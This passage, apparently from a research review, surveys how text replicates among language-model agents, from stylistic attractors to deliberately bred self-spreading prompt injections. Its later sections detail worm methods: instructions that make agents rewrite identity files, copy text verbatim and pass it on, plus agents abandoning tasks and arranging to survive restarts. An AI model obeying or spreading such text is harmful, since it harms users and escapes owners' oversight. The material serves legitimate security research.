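Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, looked for such differences among models from several companies. They had pairs of models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns and converted every message into a list of 384 numbers that represents its meaning. They then subtracted each topic's average so that the remaining numbers reflected how a model wrote more than what it was debating. When a model debated a copy of itself, its final messages clustered in a region separate from those of other models. The distance from each model's region to the nearest other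 model's region was 1.5 to 4.1 times the typical spread of its own messages. The regions also appeared when the researchers gave the models no side to argue.

These are attractors of style, much looser than the word-for-word repetition in small models. A model's topics still varied somewhat, but it kept returning to the same style. Claude Haiku, for instance, commented on the conversation itself about three times as much as the next-highest model.

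Ko and Geiping then paired different models and compared each one's behaviour with its behaviour opposite a copy of itself, to subtract the model's own habits. Claude Haiku's partners commented on the conversation more than they did with copies of themselves, while GPT-4o mini and two other models made their partners more flattering. On a scale of partner influence, where 0 means a model ended up where it would have by itself and 1 means it ended up where its partner would have, Haiku averaged 0.27 and GPT-4.1 nano 0.67.

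So a habit can pass from one model to another. But a partner might comment on the conversation only in reply to Haiku's comments, and stop once Haiku is gone. The debates had only two participants, so they couldn't show whether the habit had replicated. That would require pairing the partner with a third model and checking whether that model picked up the habit too.

Language models can share a style without exchanging text. *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025) describes prompting GPT, Claude and Gemini models to attend continuously to their own processing. The models' descriptions of the resulting state were more alike across companies than their descriptions of any comparison state. No model was shown another's answer, so the similarity presumably came from similar training or from the prompt.

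### Names that outlived their records

Agents that keep records can sustain something more elaborate than a repeated phrase. In *Emergent Culture in Minimal LLM Systems*, Jones and Hauert (2026) put three agents together for 100 cycles, with no task except to "Explore and play!" The agents remembered nothing from one cycle to the next. They could only send messages and write to a shared store, and each agent could write 5,000 characters per cycle. Software began to scramble letters and digits in messages and stored entries after about three cycles, and deleted them after about 16. All ten runs used Kimi and Gemini models, and half also used a Claude model.

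The agents began to reread old entries, summarise them and write them out again, which restarted the decay from zero. Each run produced between 75,000 and 149,000 words of stories, invented worlds and notes. Some invented names lasted almost an entire run and appeared in nearly every cycle, long after the software had deleted the entries that first contained them. Other coinages rarely lasted more than a few tens of cycles.

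A long-lived name could be an attractor, since language models tend to produce certain names for characters and places. Jones and Hauert therefore separated terms that occurred in only one run from terms that occurred in several, which might come from the models' biases. They also required a term to last at least 20 cycles with no gap of more than 10, to exclude names that agents had dropped and later reinvented. "Ghost-Orchard" and "Void Garden" each occurred in only one run and met this requirement. If the models had a strong tendency to write "Ghost-Orchard", it should have turned up in other runs, so the agents in that run were very probably getting it from one another's records.

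Some terms on the list are less convincing than others. One run's most persistent terms included "semiprime" and "Harshad", which are both kinds of whole number. The software told the agents the number of each cycle, so they could have passed on only a habit of commenting on that number and come up with the words afresh.

Jones and Hauert, following Sperber, describe the whole process as reconstruction rather than the kind of copying Dawkins had in mind, because the agents didn't reproduce their records perfectly. That seems right for the stories, but a made-up name has to keep roughly the same spelling to be recognisable. The definition used here allows imperfect copies, so a name that agents keep reading and rewriting is a plausible replicator. Nobody changed a name partway through a run to see whether the new spelling would last.

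There was also some opportunity for selection, because the store grew to 100 entries or more while the agents together read only about eight per cycle. In two runs they never reread more than a third of what they wrote. An entry that agents were more likely to open would have had a better chance of renewal, though Jones and Hauert didn't test whether the wording of a name or title mattered. They also didn't run the experiment without decay, so the names might have lasted just as well in a store that kept everything.

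In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) ran six agents for about twelve weeks on a modified version of OpenClaw, with access to the internet and a chat server. One agent, sami, rewrote its identity file around a greeting to "the next self who wakes up". The file system preserved the greeting, so the model didn't need to copy it. Sami also proposed a way for agents to prove that they were running autonomously. The others adopted it, which is better evidence that an idea passed between agents.

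The six agents used four different models, yet their chat messages were so alike that Masumori and colleagues could barely tell the agents apart with their measure. The text each agent wrote alone became much more distinctive. The shared chat style could have spread from agent to agent or suited the setting, and there is no way to tell which without a comparison group of agents kept apart from each other. The researchers also changed the agents' instructions during the run, including by removing a rule against pursuing self-preservation and replication. They present the work as a demonstration, not a controlled experiment.

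### The fresh-host test

None of these studies establishes whether the text itself causes its reappearance. An experiment could settle this by giving the text to a new instance of a model with no history of the loop, and comparing the reply with what the same model writes without the text.

A phrase that appears in 90% of replies when the host has just read it is replicating only weakly if it also appears in 85% of replies to unrelated messages, because reading it has added only five percentage points. If it never appears in 100 replies to unrelated messages, its natural rate is probably below 3%, and nearly all of the 90% must come from the host having read it.

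This comparison can hardly detect copying when a phrase is already common. The experimenter should also make an arbitrary change, such as replacing "happy to help" with "happy to help on Tuesdays", and see which version reappears. The misspelling in Hintze's genome was an accidental marker of this kind.

A third comparison is with unrelated texts, because some models repeat nearly everything. If the host repeats those texts just as readily, it is copying the candidate text, but the candidate's wording gives it no advantage.

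| What the fresh host reads | If the model favours the text anyway | If the wording gets the text copied | If the model repeats whatever it reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| The text | The text comes back | The text comes back | The text comes back |
| The text with an arbitrary change | The original wording returns | The change persists | The change persists |
| An unrelated text | The candidate text appears | Neither text appears | The unrelated text comes back |

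A replicator's copies have to cause further copies, so the experimenter should send each reply to another fresh host, for several hops. If the original loop alternated between two messages, such as thanks and an offer of help, the experimenter would have to look for the change two steps later. Using a different model as the host would show whether the text depends on one model's tendencies.

The same method would work for the other cases. To test the spiral emojis, one could insert a few messages full of anchor emojis into a new conversation between two instances of Claude and see whether they continue with anchors or go back to spirals. To test the invented names, one could give three new agents a store containing a single story about a "Ghost-Quarry" and check whether the agents still use that name after the original entry is gone.

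Stenzel and colleagues had already done the first part, though they did not describe it this way. Their monologue model had no memory, so each step effectively gave the text to a fresh host. They did not include the altered text or count how often the phrases appear unprompted. Adding both would take little work, since their code is public and the models are small enough to run with little compute.

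## How content changes and is selected as models pass it on

As a text passes through many models, biased retelling alters each copy, usually toward the model's own habits, and selection makes some versions more numerous than others. If the word "urgent" becomes more common on a message board, agents may be adding it to messages that lacked it, or messages that contain it may be getting more reposts. The word contributes to its own spread only if including it causes a message to be copied more.

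### Where retelling leads without selection

Psychologists study retelling with transmission chains, experiments in which each participant's output is the next one's input. Griffiths and Kalish analyzed such chains mathematically in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (2007). In their model, each learner sees examples from the previous learner, infers the rule behind them and produces examples for the next. A learner starts with a prior, the probability it gives each rule before seeing any examples, and updates it using Bayes' theorem. It then picks a rule at random according to the updated probabilities. As the chain gets longer, the probability that a learner picks a given rule approaches that rule's prior probability, whatever rule the chain started with.

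For example, suppose each agent must work out whether a team writes the day or the year first in dates, and sees only one date, written by the previous agent. Every agent starts out 80% confident in day-first and follows its chosen style 90% of the time.

- An agent that sees a day-first date becomes 97% confident in day-first, because (0.8 × 0.9) / (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1) = 0.97.
- An agent that sees a year-first date is left 31% confident in day-first, because (0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.31.

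If one agent uses year-first, the next switches to day-first with a probability of 0.1 × 0.97 + 0.9 × 0.31, or about 37%. The probability of a switch the other way is only about 9%. If the first agent uses year-first, the chance of day-first is 37% for the second agent, 57% for the third, 68% for the fourth and almost exactly 80% for the eleventh. If the first agent uses day-first, the chance falls from 100% to the same 80%.

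The day-first style is therefore an attractor. Every agent writes one date for one reader, so neither style leaves more copies than the other, but day-first still comes to dominate.

The result assumes that all learners have the same prior and that the chain can eventually move from any rule to any other. Perfect copying would break the second assumption, because the chain would keep its first style forever. The result also depends on learners picking rules at random. If each agent in the example always chose the likelier style, it would adopt the style of the date it saw, and in the long run the two styles would be equally common despite the 80% prior for day-first. If that prior were above 90%, agents would choose day-first whatever they saw.

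Language models aren't perfect Bayesian learners, but Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, found that GPT-4 behaved much as the theory predicts. In one task, they gave GPT-4 a man's age and asked it to predict how long he would live. Software then chose a random age between 1 and that prediction for the next question. Across the tasks, answers settled into a stable pattern within 11 steps. Estimates of how often a coin lands heads drifted toward 0% or 100%, as people's did in similar experiments. But software generated each new question from a formula, so these chains were simpler than those formed by agents writing to each other.

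### What chains of language models keep

Whole texts also change in consistent directions as models pass them on. Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023), in *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, had ChatGPT summarise a story, then summarise its own summary, for three steps. They ran five chains in each of five experiments. In a story about a flight to Australia, ChatGPT kept more of the unpleasant details, such as a neighbour with a nasty cold, than the pleasant ones, such as a move to business class. In other texts it favoured social information, gender stereotypes and threats. People show the same biases, and Acerbi and Stubbersfield suggest that the model learned them from text that people wrote.

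Most of the change came in the first summary, and the stories were largely stable after that. These chains are therefore better evidence of what a single summary drops than of slow drift.

Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, ran much longer chains. They gave 20 starting texts to six models and ran each chain for 50 steps, telling the models to rephrase the text, take inspiration from it or continue it. They measured toxicity, positivity, reading difficulty and length at every step. Toxicity quickly fell to near zero. Length depended on the model: GPT-3.5 tended to shorten texts and GPT-4o mini to lengthen them. The attractors, meaning the values these properties drifted toward, were weakest when models had to rephrase the text and strongest when they could continue it freely.

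The results after one step were often a poor guide to the results after fifty. In one comparison, Mistral's texts were less toxic than a small Llama model's after the first step, but after nine steps the Llama model's were much less toxic than Mistral's.

Perez and colleagues calculated an attractor's strength from how much a text's final value depended on its starting value. If texts that start 10 points apart end 2 points apart on average, the slope is 0.2 and the strength is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. A high strength means that the starting value has little effect on the final one, but the texts can still end up different. The positivity scores from two Llama models, for example, ended in two clusters. Two texts can also have the same positivity and length but nothing else in common.

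*The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) points out that telling agents to relay a message "as accurately as possible" may make it look more stable than it would otherwise be, so the study also ran chains of 15 agents without that instruction. The version without it is probably closer to ordinary use, because working agents are seldom told to preserve one another's wording.

In a later study, *Lost Before Translation* (2026), people read either original texts or versions that AI models had retold 100 times. The study describes retelling as a filter whose effects readers may not notice, or may even reward. If readers prefer the altered version and share it more, selection will favor the same changes that retelling introduces.

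### Separating selection from retelling

In 1970 the population geneticist George Price published an equation that divides any change in a population into selection and imperfect copying. Let z be 1 if a message contains "urgent" and 0 if it doesn't, and let w be the number of copies the message leaves. Then:

w̄ Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

A bar means an average over all the messages, so Δz̄ is the change in the share that contain "urgent" after one round of copying. The covariance, Cov(w, z), measures selection and is positive if messages containing "urgent" have more copies than others. The last term measures the effect of retelling and gives more weight to messages with more copies. In it, Δz is the average difference between a message and its copies, and E is the average over all messages.

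Suppose 20 of 100 messages contain "urgent". Each of them leaves three copies and each of the other 80 leaves one, so there are 140 copies in total and w̄ is 1.4. The covariance is 0.6 − 1.4 × 0.2 = 0.32. With perfect copying, the share of urgent messages would rise by 0.32 / 1.4, or 23 percentage points, to 43%.

But suppose agents drop the word from half of the copies as they reword them. The retelling term is then 0.2 × 3 × (−0.5) = −0.3, which lowers the share by 21 percentage points. The share rises only from 20% to 21%, and would level off at 25% if the same rates continued. Someone who tracked only the share might conclude that the word had little effect, even though it tripled the number of copies.

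A positive covariance doesn't prove that the word caused the extra copies, since the urgent messages may have gone out when more agents were active. Testing this would require sending otherwise identical messages with and without the word.

### What does the selecting

Selection among agents doesn't require anyone to want a text to spread. Ordinary software features can do it.

In the simplest case, a message board ranks posts by votes, which shows popular posts to more agents without changing the text. Votes affect copying only indirectly, by giving a post more readers who might copy it.

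Retrieval also selects notes without changing their wording. An agent may have more saved notes than fit in its context, so software searches them and loads those that best match the current task. A note saying "check the file format before you start" will match many more tasks than a note about one unusual bug, so general advice gets more chances to influence what the agent writes next.

When an agent's context fills up, its software may replace the older part with a summary, which rewords some items and omits others. This may happen many times in a long-running agent. If newer models have the preferences that Acerbi and Stubbersfield found, a warning is more likely to stay in the summary than a neutral fact.

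Code is selected more strictly, because automated tests can reject a copy that doesn't work. Agents often reuse functions from elsewhere in a project, and the tests favor copies that preserve whatever is tested. Comments don't affect the tests, so a strange remark in a useful function can spread with it, like the misspelling in Hintze's genomes.

### How many errors a text can survive

In the example of the urgent messages, an urgent message leaves three copies for every one that a plain message leaves. Half of the three keep the word, which makes 1.5 urgent copies for each plain one, so the word persists. If agents dropped it from more than two-thirds of the copies, it would disappear despite its threefold advantage.

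The chemist Manfred Eigen described this limit, called the error threshold, for self-copying molecules in 1971. If a favoured version leaves σ times as many copies as its competitors and a fraction Q of those copies are exact, it can persist only if σQ is greater than 1. Below the threshold, copying continues but altered versions crowd out the original.

If each token in a text of L tokens is copied correctly with probability q, Q is q^L. A 300-token text with a q of 0.999 therefore has a Q of about 74%. After ten hops, about 5% of copies would come from an unbroken series of exact copies. The table gives the share of exact copies for other error rates, and the longest text that could persist with a twofold or tenfold advantage.

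| Chance of copying each token correctly | Exact copies of a 300-token text | Longest text with a twofold advantage | Longest text with a tenfold advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9999 | 97% | about 6,900 tokens | about 23,000 tokens |
| 0.999 | 74% | about 690 tokens | about 2,300 tokens |
| 0.99 | 5% | about 69 tokens | about 230 tokens |

Accurate copying helps a long text more than popularity does. Cutting the error rate to a tenth increases the maximum text length about tenfold, whereas raising the advantage from twofold to tenfold increases it only about 3.3 times.

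These figures assume that every token matters and that nothing repairs mistakes, but neither is true of most prose. A paraphrase can change nearly every token and keep the request. If the request takes up only ten of the 300 tokens and the rest can change freely, 99% of copies will keep it intact at a q of 0.999. Only errors in what the next copy depends on reduce copying fidelity, so the relevant figure is 99% rather than 74%.

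Models also correct errors. A model that sees "tell the othr agents" will probably pass on "tell the other agents". But it can also remove deliberately unusual wording, so correction helps familiar messages more than strange ones. Requests for word-for-word copying, like those in the evolved *Mind Viruses* texts, may limit these changes.

Small errors can still be fatal. Dropping "not" from "do not delete the shared file" changes one token and reverses the meaning.

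### Biases that spread without being mentioned

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found that a model trained on seemingly meaningless data from a biased model could pick up the bias, even though the data never mentioned it. They called this "subliminal learning".

Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Thought Virus*, tested whether something similar could spread through conversation, without training. Favouring an unrelated number can change a model's other preferences, so they tried all 1,000 three-digit numbers on a small version of Qwen to find those that made it most likely to name a particular animal as its favourite. They then instructed the first of six agents to love one of these numbers and spread that love. Each agent talked only to the next, and the researchers discarded the few conversations that mentioned the animal. Afterwards they asked every agent for its favourite animal.

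The bias reached the last agent but became much weaker. For lions, the most effective number made the first agent about 1,386 times as likely to name lions as a model with no prior conversation, and the sixth agent 9.4 times as likely. These multiples are large partly because the normal rate was very low. The first agent can't have named lions more than 100% of the time, so the normal rate must have been below 0.08%, and the sixth agent's rate below 0.7%.

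Conversations about random numbers also changed the agents' answers, so they make a better comparison. Compared with random numbers, the best lion number made the first agent about 66 times as likely to name lions, and the sixth agent about six times as likely. By the sixth agent, the difference was statistically significant for only three of ten animals.

The researchers also looked for numbers that made agents more or less truthful. They compared agents that had discussed "truthful" numbers with agents that had discussed "deceitful" ones on a test of common misconceptions. The average gap in accuracy was 1 percentage point for the first agent and 0.4 points for the third. The difference was statistically reliable but small.

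The number was visible, so the agents were passing on an ordinary message with a hidden side effect. The model's own associations could recreate the love of lions wherever the number arrived, so it didn't have to be copied from one agent to the next. There is also no evidence that the love of lions helped the number spread. The side effect depends on the model, so an agent running a different model might repeat the number without any change in its view of lions.

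This is a poor example of an unplanned replicator because the effect fades and was started deliberately. But it means that reading agents' messages, or filtering them for suspicious content, may not reveal everything the messages pass on.

### The slow route through training data

Text can also pass from one model to another through training. A model's output gets onto the web, a company collects it, and the next model learns from it. Unlike text in a conversation, training text can change the next model's weights and so affect everything it writes.

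When models train repeatedly on model output, variety tends to shrink and rare material disappears, a process called model collapse. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, compare it to the transmission chains that Griffiths and Kalish analysed. They trained two models on 50,000 passages of existing text, then trained each new generation on passages written by the previous one, for ten generations. Each generation started from a fresh copy of the original model, so only the text carried changes forward.

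Their experiment separates the effects of retelling from those of selection. In the first version, all the text went into the next round of training. In the second, a random 70% was used. In the third, another model scored the passages on how well they conveyed information, and only the top-scoring 70% was used.

Guo and colleagues measured how consistently sentences with similar meanings had similar structures. Without a filter, the score rose to 0.47 by the third generation, then fell to 0.31 by the tenth. Only the quality filter kept the score up, so the benefit came from the choice of passages, not just from having fewer of them. Uncommon word forms also disappeared before common ones.

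A phrase that arises by chance has difficulty spreading through training data. It starts out rare, so it is likely to be lost unless something selects for it. Companies also commonly remove duplicate passages from training data, which hinders text that spreads by exact copying. Each generation of models can take months, whereas a message can pass through ten agents in minutes.

Variety would probably shrink more slowly in practice than in the experiment, because companies usually mix text written by people into the training data. This would slow the loss of rare phrases but also dilute any phrase that models had begun to spread. A phrase would be more likely to survive if people liked it enough to quote it, since it would then appear in human writing as well.

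### Code that models keep rewriting

In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) found that a model repeatedly changing a program usually returned to the same few designs. They ran 150 chains of 300 changes each, using 50 differently worded instructions and three starting programs. The programs were written in a small language for steering an agent around a grid. The experiment accepted any valid change, whether or not it improved the program, so selection played no part.

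The researchers counted both exact programs and underlying structures, with programs sharing a structure if they differed only in details such as "turn left" in place of "turn right". The model, a small version of Gemini, produced fewer than 20 structures in 300 steps in 87% of the chains. The median was about ten. When ordinary random mutation replaced the model, chains averaged about 143 structures, so the language allowed much more variety. Some of the model's chains ended up alternating between two programs.

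The number of structures depended heavily on the wording of the instruction. Asking for "a small mutation" produced an average of 1.7 structures, while asking for "exploratory modifications" produced 140. The number also varied by model. In one chain, Claude Sonnet 4 never left its first structure, but GPT-5 Mini with reasoning turned on produced up to 225. Each model had only one run per instruction, so the ranking of models is uncertain.

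Gurkan and colleagues cite similar results for other kinds of content. Repeated paraphrasing often ends up alternating between two versions of a text, and 700 loops that turned text into pictures and back converged on 12 visual themes.

Two projects may therefore contain nearly identical generated functions even though neither copied the other. The fresh-host test, run on instances of the model that haven't seen the function, can show how likely this is.

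It also makes a model's changes different from the random changes in a soup. A model is far more likely to produce working code, but it may keep producing the same code. If one of its usual designs happened to include copying itself, many unconnected agents could write the same copier. If none of them did, repeated rewriting might never produce a copier, or might remove one that had appeared by accident. The grid programs don't show which is more likely, because their instructions let them sense their surroundings, move and turn, but not copy anything.

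## Instructions made to spread from agent to agent

Researchers have deliberately written texts that spread from one AI agent to the next, and their experiments show how well such a text can spread once it exists. In some, software stores and delivers an exact copy of the text, however the model responds to it. In others, a model has to write the text out again, and it may reword the text or refuse.

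### Copying by software and copying by models

*Here Comes The AI Worm* (Cohen, Bitton and Nassi, 2024) introduces Morris II, a worm named after the 1988 Morris worm. It was designed for AI email assistants that store incoming mail and put relevant old messages into the model's context when drafting new ones. If an infected email is among those messages, the model reads an instruction to do something harmful, such as reveal private details, and to repeat the whole text in its reply. The recipient's assistant stores the reply, and the cycle can start again.

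*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the tests used 2,000 messages from 20 employees of the energy company Enron. In one configuration, about one in five emails the model generated infected a new assistant. Nobody had to click on anything, but the assistants had to store and retrieve mail automatically. The tests ran in a controlled system, not on public email.

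Papadopoulos and colleagues count the spread of Morris II as copying by the architecture, because the mail store keeps every message word for word. But the model also has to repeat the text in its reply, so Morris II needs copying by both the architecture and the model.

In *Prompt Infection*, Lee and Tiwari (2024) tested an attack that relies more on models. They used chains of agents in which the first agent read a document containing a hidden instruction, and each later agent worked on what earlier ones had written. The instruction told every agent to abandon its task, do something harmful and repeat the instruction to the next agent. For comparison, they tested a second version that told the first agent what to say to the second but included no instruction to make further copies.

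When agents could see only part of the earlier conversation, the version without copying had difficulty getting past two agents. Copying made less difference when GPT-4o agents could see the whole conversation. It raised the success rate for scams, malware and manipulated content by only about 14%, presumably because later agents could read the original instruction themselves.

GPT-4o ignored the attack more often than the older GPT-3.5, but when it complied, it made fewer incomplete copies. A more capable model can therefore copy such instructions more reliably when it doesn't reject them.

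Lee and Tiwari also simulated towns of 10 to 50 agents that talked in random pairs. Each agent's software loaded the three memories with the highest scores for importance, relevance and recency, and the model rated each memory's importance. When the infectious text manipulated this rating, it reached all 10 agents in the smallest town after an average of 4.7 turns, and all 50 in the largest after about 11. Without the manipulation, the number of infected agents soon fell to zero. The model could copy the text in both cases, but the text lasted only if the memory software kept retrieving it.

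Infection took fewer turns per agent in larger towns. Lee and Tiwari suggest that it became more efficient there, but any spread that roughly doubles each turn will show the same pattern, since going from 10 carriers to 50 takes only a little over two more doublings.

In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of copying on OpenClaw agents. Their text got an agent to add the text to its operating instructions, a file that OpenClaw loads at every start. The agent then spread the text by linking to a web page, recommending a skill or writing the text in a message. A web page or skill gives every agent the same file, so the architecture does the copying, but only if a model opens the link or installs the skill. When the text spreads in a message, the model has to reproduce it.

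The researchers followed 30 chains of up to five hops for each method. The average chain lasted 4.8 hops with skills, 4.1 with web pages and 3.0 with messages. As models rewrote the messages, the instructions became vaguer, and an order from a coordinator turned into a suggestion from a peer. This happened even though carriers asked each new host to paste back what it had saved so they could correct any differences.

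The attack succeeded in 63% of 2,250 trials across five models, from 40% with Kimi-K2.5 to 84% with MiniMax-M2.5. A trial counted as a success if the agent saved the text, carried out a harmful action after a restart and then passed the text on. An agent carrying the text had up to three attempts at each new agent, of up to eight turns each, so these rates don't show how often a single message would work.

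Blocking the harmful commands had little effect on the spread, because agents that couldn't carry them out still saved the text and sent it to others. OpenClaw's sandbox stopped the spread completely, because it discarded any changes that agents made to their operating instructions. None of the 82 public configuration files that Zhang and colleagues analysed had the sandbox turned on. Public files may not be typical, but they suggest that many owners leave it off.

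### An ideology in a team of programmers

The texts in *Mind Viruses* spread openly, through persuasion in conversation. In one set of experiments, Papadopoulos and colleagues used a team of six coding agents that shared files, took tasks from a queue and could message each other. The researchers put an ideology in one agent's standing instructions and allowed that agent only to send messages. The ideologies ranged from a love of whales to the supremacy of AI or of a particular country.

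Each agent ran for 30 turns. The others then received a warning that their context was about to disappear and had one last chance to save notes. Another model scored each agent's notes from 0 to 3. An agent counted as infected only if its notes scored 3, which required clear advocacy of the ideology.

In one run, a team of Claude Haiku 4.5 agents working on ordinary code took up whale conservation. They wrote specifications for translating whale sounds and recruited each other to the project. In another run, Gemini 3 Flash agents adopted an ideology of AI supremacy, dropped their assigned work and set up ways for it to survive a restart. More serious behaviour was rare, and the agents sent commands to the cloud service they were running on in only one of 20 trials.

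Harmless ideologies spread in more models than harmful ones. AI supremacy spread among Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 agents, but not among Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4 agents. Concern for the welfare of AI systems spread in all six models except DeepSeek, whose agents didn't save it to their notes, apparently because they were less capable.

These results are weaker evidence of replication than they might seem, because the first agent could message all five of the others and did much of the spreading itself, as a spammer would. When the researchers let the first agent contact only one teammate, who could then contact the rest, the ideology usually did not spread beyond that teammate.

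### Breeding texts that survive a context wipe

In the second set of experiments, the text had to survive without its original sender. A carrier and a clean agent each had ten turns in which they could exchange messages. The software then wiped their contexts, leaving only their files. Any newly infected agent went on to meet other clean agents.

Papadopoulos and colleagues fixed the number of meetings at each hop and divided them evenly among the current carriers. If every carrier had met several new agents, the number of carriers would soon have become too large to simulate. The infection rate for each hop was the share of its meetings that produced a new carrier.

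To find texts that could spread this way, the researchers bred them:

1. A language model wrote nine candidate texts.
2. The researchers ran each candidate through short chains of two hops and scored its best chain. A text earned points if carriers tried to pass it on, if new agents saved it and, where it called for an action, if they did what it said.
3. They kept the three best texts, with a penalty for being too similar to one another.
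4. A language model, Kimi K2.5, read transcripts of the best chains, looked for weaknesses and wrote three new versions of each survivor.
5. The process repeated for up to 14 generations or so.

The researchers scored only the best chain, so a mediocre text could do well by luck. They therefore retested promising texts over five hops, usually with 20 meetings at each hop.

This is selection, but the variation was very different from random copying errors, because Kimi K2.5 had information about the goal and could identify why a text had failed. It also introduced its own writing habits into the texts, including most of their recurring talk of consciousness and resonance.

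Some of the texts carried ideologies, as in the coding team. Four others each called for a specific action: saving a cryptocurrency advertisement, secretly labelling saved code, deleting a user's files or running an installation script from an unknown source. All four spread reliably among both Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash agents. Infection rates dropped slightly at the second hop, then stayed roughly constant.

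The researchers had put the text in the first agent's identity file. Of the later carriers, 88% had saved it in their identity file and 12% only in other files. The table shows what happened when they met clean agents.

| Where the carrier had the text | New agent infected | Carrier failed to pass it on | New agent didn't adopt it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent, identity file | 61% | 1% | 38% |
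| Later carriers, identity file | 55% | 23% | 22% |
| Later carriers, other files | 17% | 68% | 14% |

Taken together, the two groups of later carriers infected the other agent in about 50% of meetings. The first agent almost always passed the text on, probably because its identity file contained nothing else. Later carriers also had OpenClaw's default instructions, and often had files from earlier work to distract them.

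Where the carrier kept the text made less difference among meetings in which it passed the text on. In those meetings, new agents became infected about 71% of the time if the carrier kept the text in its identity file and about 55% of the time if the text was elsewhere.

The chain also comes close to the fresh-host test, which distinguishes a replicator from an attractor. Every new agent started with clean files and would be very unlikely to start advertising the same cryptocurrency on its own, so these texts were replicators rather than something the models tended to write anyway.

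### Which agents resisted

Susceptibility varied greatly between models, and more capable models weren't always less susceptible. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune to the four action texts. Even when the researchers put one in its identity file, it removed the text and warned the other agent. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also very resistant, though less so when its identity file was empty. GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, although it had resisted AI supremacy in the coding team.

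The researchers bred the action texts mainly on Claude Haiku 4.5, so infection rates in other models could be low partly because the texts didn't suit those models. This explanation is less likely for Sonnet 4.6, because breeding texts specifically against it also failed. Anthropic makes the Claude models and was involved in the study, which is another reason to want an independent comparison.

Harmful content spread less easily in the chain too. No harmful ideology spread among Claude Haiku 4.5 agents, and repeated attempts to breed a text that stole their secrets failed, though similar attempts had some success with Gemini 3 Flash. More agents became carriers than performed the action exactly as instructed, because some inspected the unknown installation script before running it.

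Agents with empty identity files were easier to infect than those with OpenClaw's defaults. Giving agents a strong personality, such as a pirate's, didn't protect them from the action texts. Telling agents they were on a social network made them more suspicious and substantially reduced infection.

The most effective protection was a single paragraph in the identity file, with a warning about self-spreading ideas and an instruction not to comply with requests to do something and pass it on. Agents with this warning were almost completely immune. The researchers then bred texts for 15 generations to get past it with Claude Haiku 4.5, testing more than 150. None spread beyond one hop, and only one of the re-bred cryptocurrency texts spread even that far, about 5% of the time.

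Papadopoulos and colleagues think the warning worked because it described obvious requests to pass a text on, and their texts couldn't spread without one. A subtler text might escape notice, but in their experiments texts without a clear request died out anyway.

Warnings did much less in the study by Zhang and colleagues. Their strongest warning told agents to ignore outsiders' requests to change their settings or files, and it reduced the attack's success rate from 65% to 37%. The two studies used mostly different models. Zhang and colleagues' carriers could also keep trying, and their text was written as a normal setup step rather than an idea to spread. The near-total immunity in *Mind Viruses* may therefore not extend to every route or kind of text.

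### Failure on a simulated social network

Papadopoulos and colleagues also built a private imitation of Moltbook and filled it with posts by six agents. For a text to spread there, an agent had to read it in a post, save it, and, after a context wipe, write a new post that could infect another reader.

The researchers bred texts for this setting but never found one that infected an agent at the second hop. This was true even for a harmless text and for agents with empty identity files. A few posts did infect their first readers, but the posts those readers wrote were too diluted to infect any other agents. For example, one agent turned clear instructions for welcoming newcomers into a philosophical reflection on what welcoming meant.

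Spreading worked best when software did the copying. The researchers changed the installation script so that running it replaced an agent's identity file with an infected one. An agent then only had to write a post that got another agent to run the script. With the same text, this worked about 60% of the time for Gemini 3 Flash, about 5% for GPT-5.4, and never for Claude Haiku 4.5. The researchers tested only one hop.

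The simulation may have made spreading artificially hard in some ways. After the wipe, for example, agents saw posts by the same few accounts and may have thought there was no one new to tell. But the researchers think spreading would be even harder on a real network, and they found no clear case of sustained spread between agents when they searched actual Moltbook posts.

### Why the message drifted

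Some texts kept spreading after they had lost their original message. Papadopoulos and colleagues measured this loss by asking carriers questions that would reveal the ideology, such as whether China was culturally superior, and scoring the answers from 0 to 2. In some chains the score fell steadily over ten hops while the infection rate held up.

The messages changed, but they kept a reason to leave a message for the next agent. An argument for AI rights, for instance, became a promise to treat other minds as real and tell them to do the same. A claim that agents depended on American technology became concern about the type of processor and operating system they ran on.

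One cause was the default identity file. Agents were often reluctant to overwrite it, so they merged the ideology with OpenClaw's instructions to be helpful and resourceful, which made the ideology milder. The other cause was that agents usually retold the ideas in their own words, and these versions were shorter and more acceptable to other agents.

Even texts bred for the coding team, where agents didn't face context wipes between meetings, sometimes did well in the chain. Three of the six ideologies lasted ten hops, but the carriers' ideology scores were low and tended to fall. The texts for AI supremacy and German dominance didn't infect any new agents.

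When the researchers bred ideological texts in the chain, they rewarded texts for both spreading and keeping their ideology. Many of the winning texts demanded word-for-word copying of at least some passages. This made the copies more accurate, because a host that obeyed would reproduce the text instead of summarising it. Gemini 3 Flash often agreed to replace its whole identity file. Claude Haiku 4.5 agreed less often, so texts bred on it relied on extra files that agents also shared word for word.

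The preference for exact copying came partly from the researchers' goal of preserving the ideology. A text that didn't have to preserve an ideology could change its subject completely and still succeed, as long as it kept prompting agents to pass something on. But exact copying also preserves the request to spread, and a text that loses that request soon dies out. The four action texts all included instructions to copy them exactly, which helps to explain their steady infection rates.

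### Twenty hops

Even texts that ask for exact copies sometimes change. To see whether such changes could improve a text, Papadopoulos and colleagues ran the four action texts through 20 hops, with 20 meetings at each. Between hops, they deleted every file except the identity file to follow changes in one place. All four texts reached the last hop.

The texts changed in different ways. Copies of the one about the installation script eventually kept only part of the original. Copies of the cryptocurrency text split into two groups, one that gradually drifted from the original and one that had almost nothing in common with it. Changes to the other two texts tended to die out, and most of the surviving copies were identical to the originals.

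The researchers then tested surviving versions in 50 new meetings each. Some versions of the cryptocurrency and installation texts infected more agents than the originals had. The surviving changes included:

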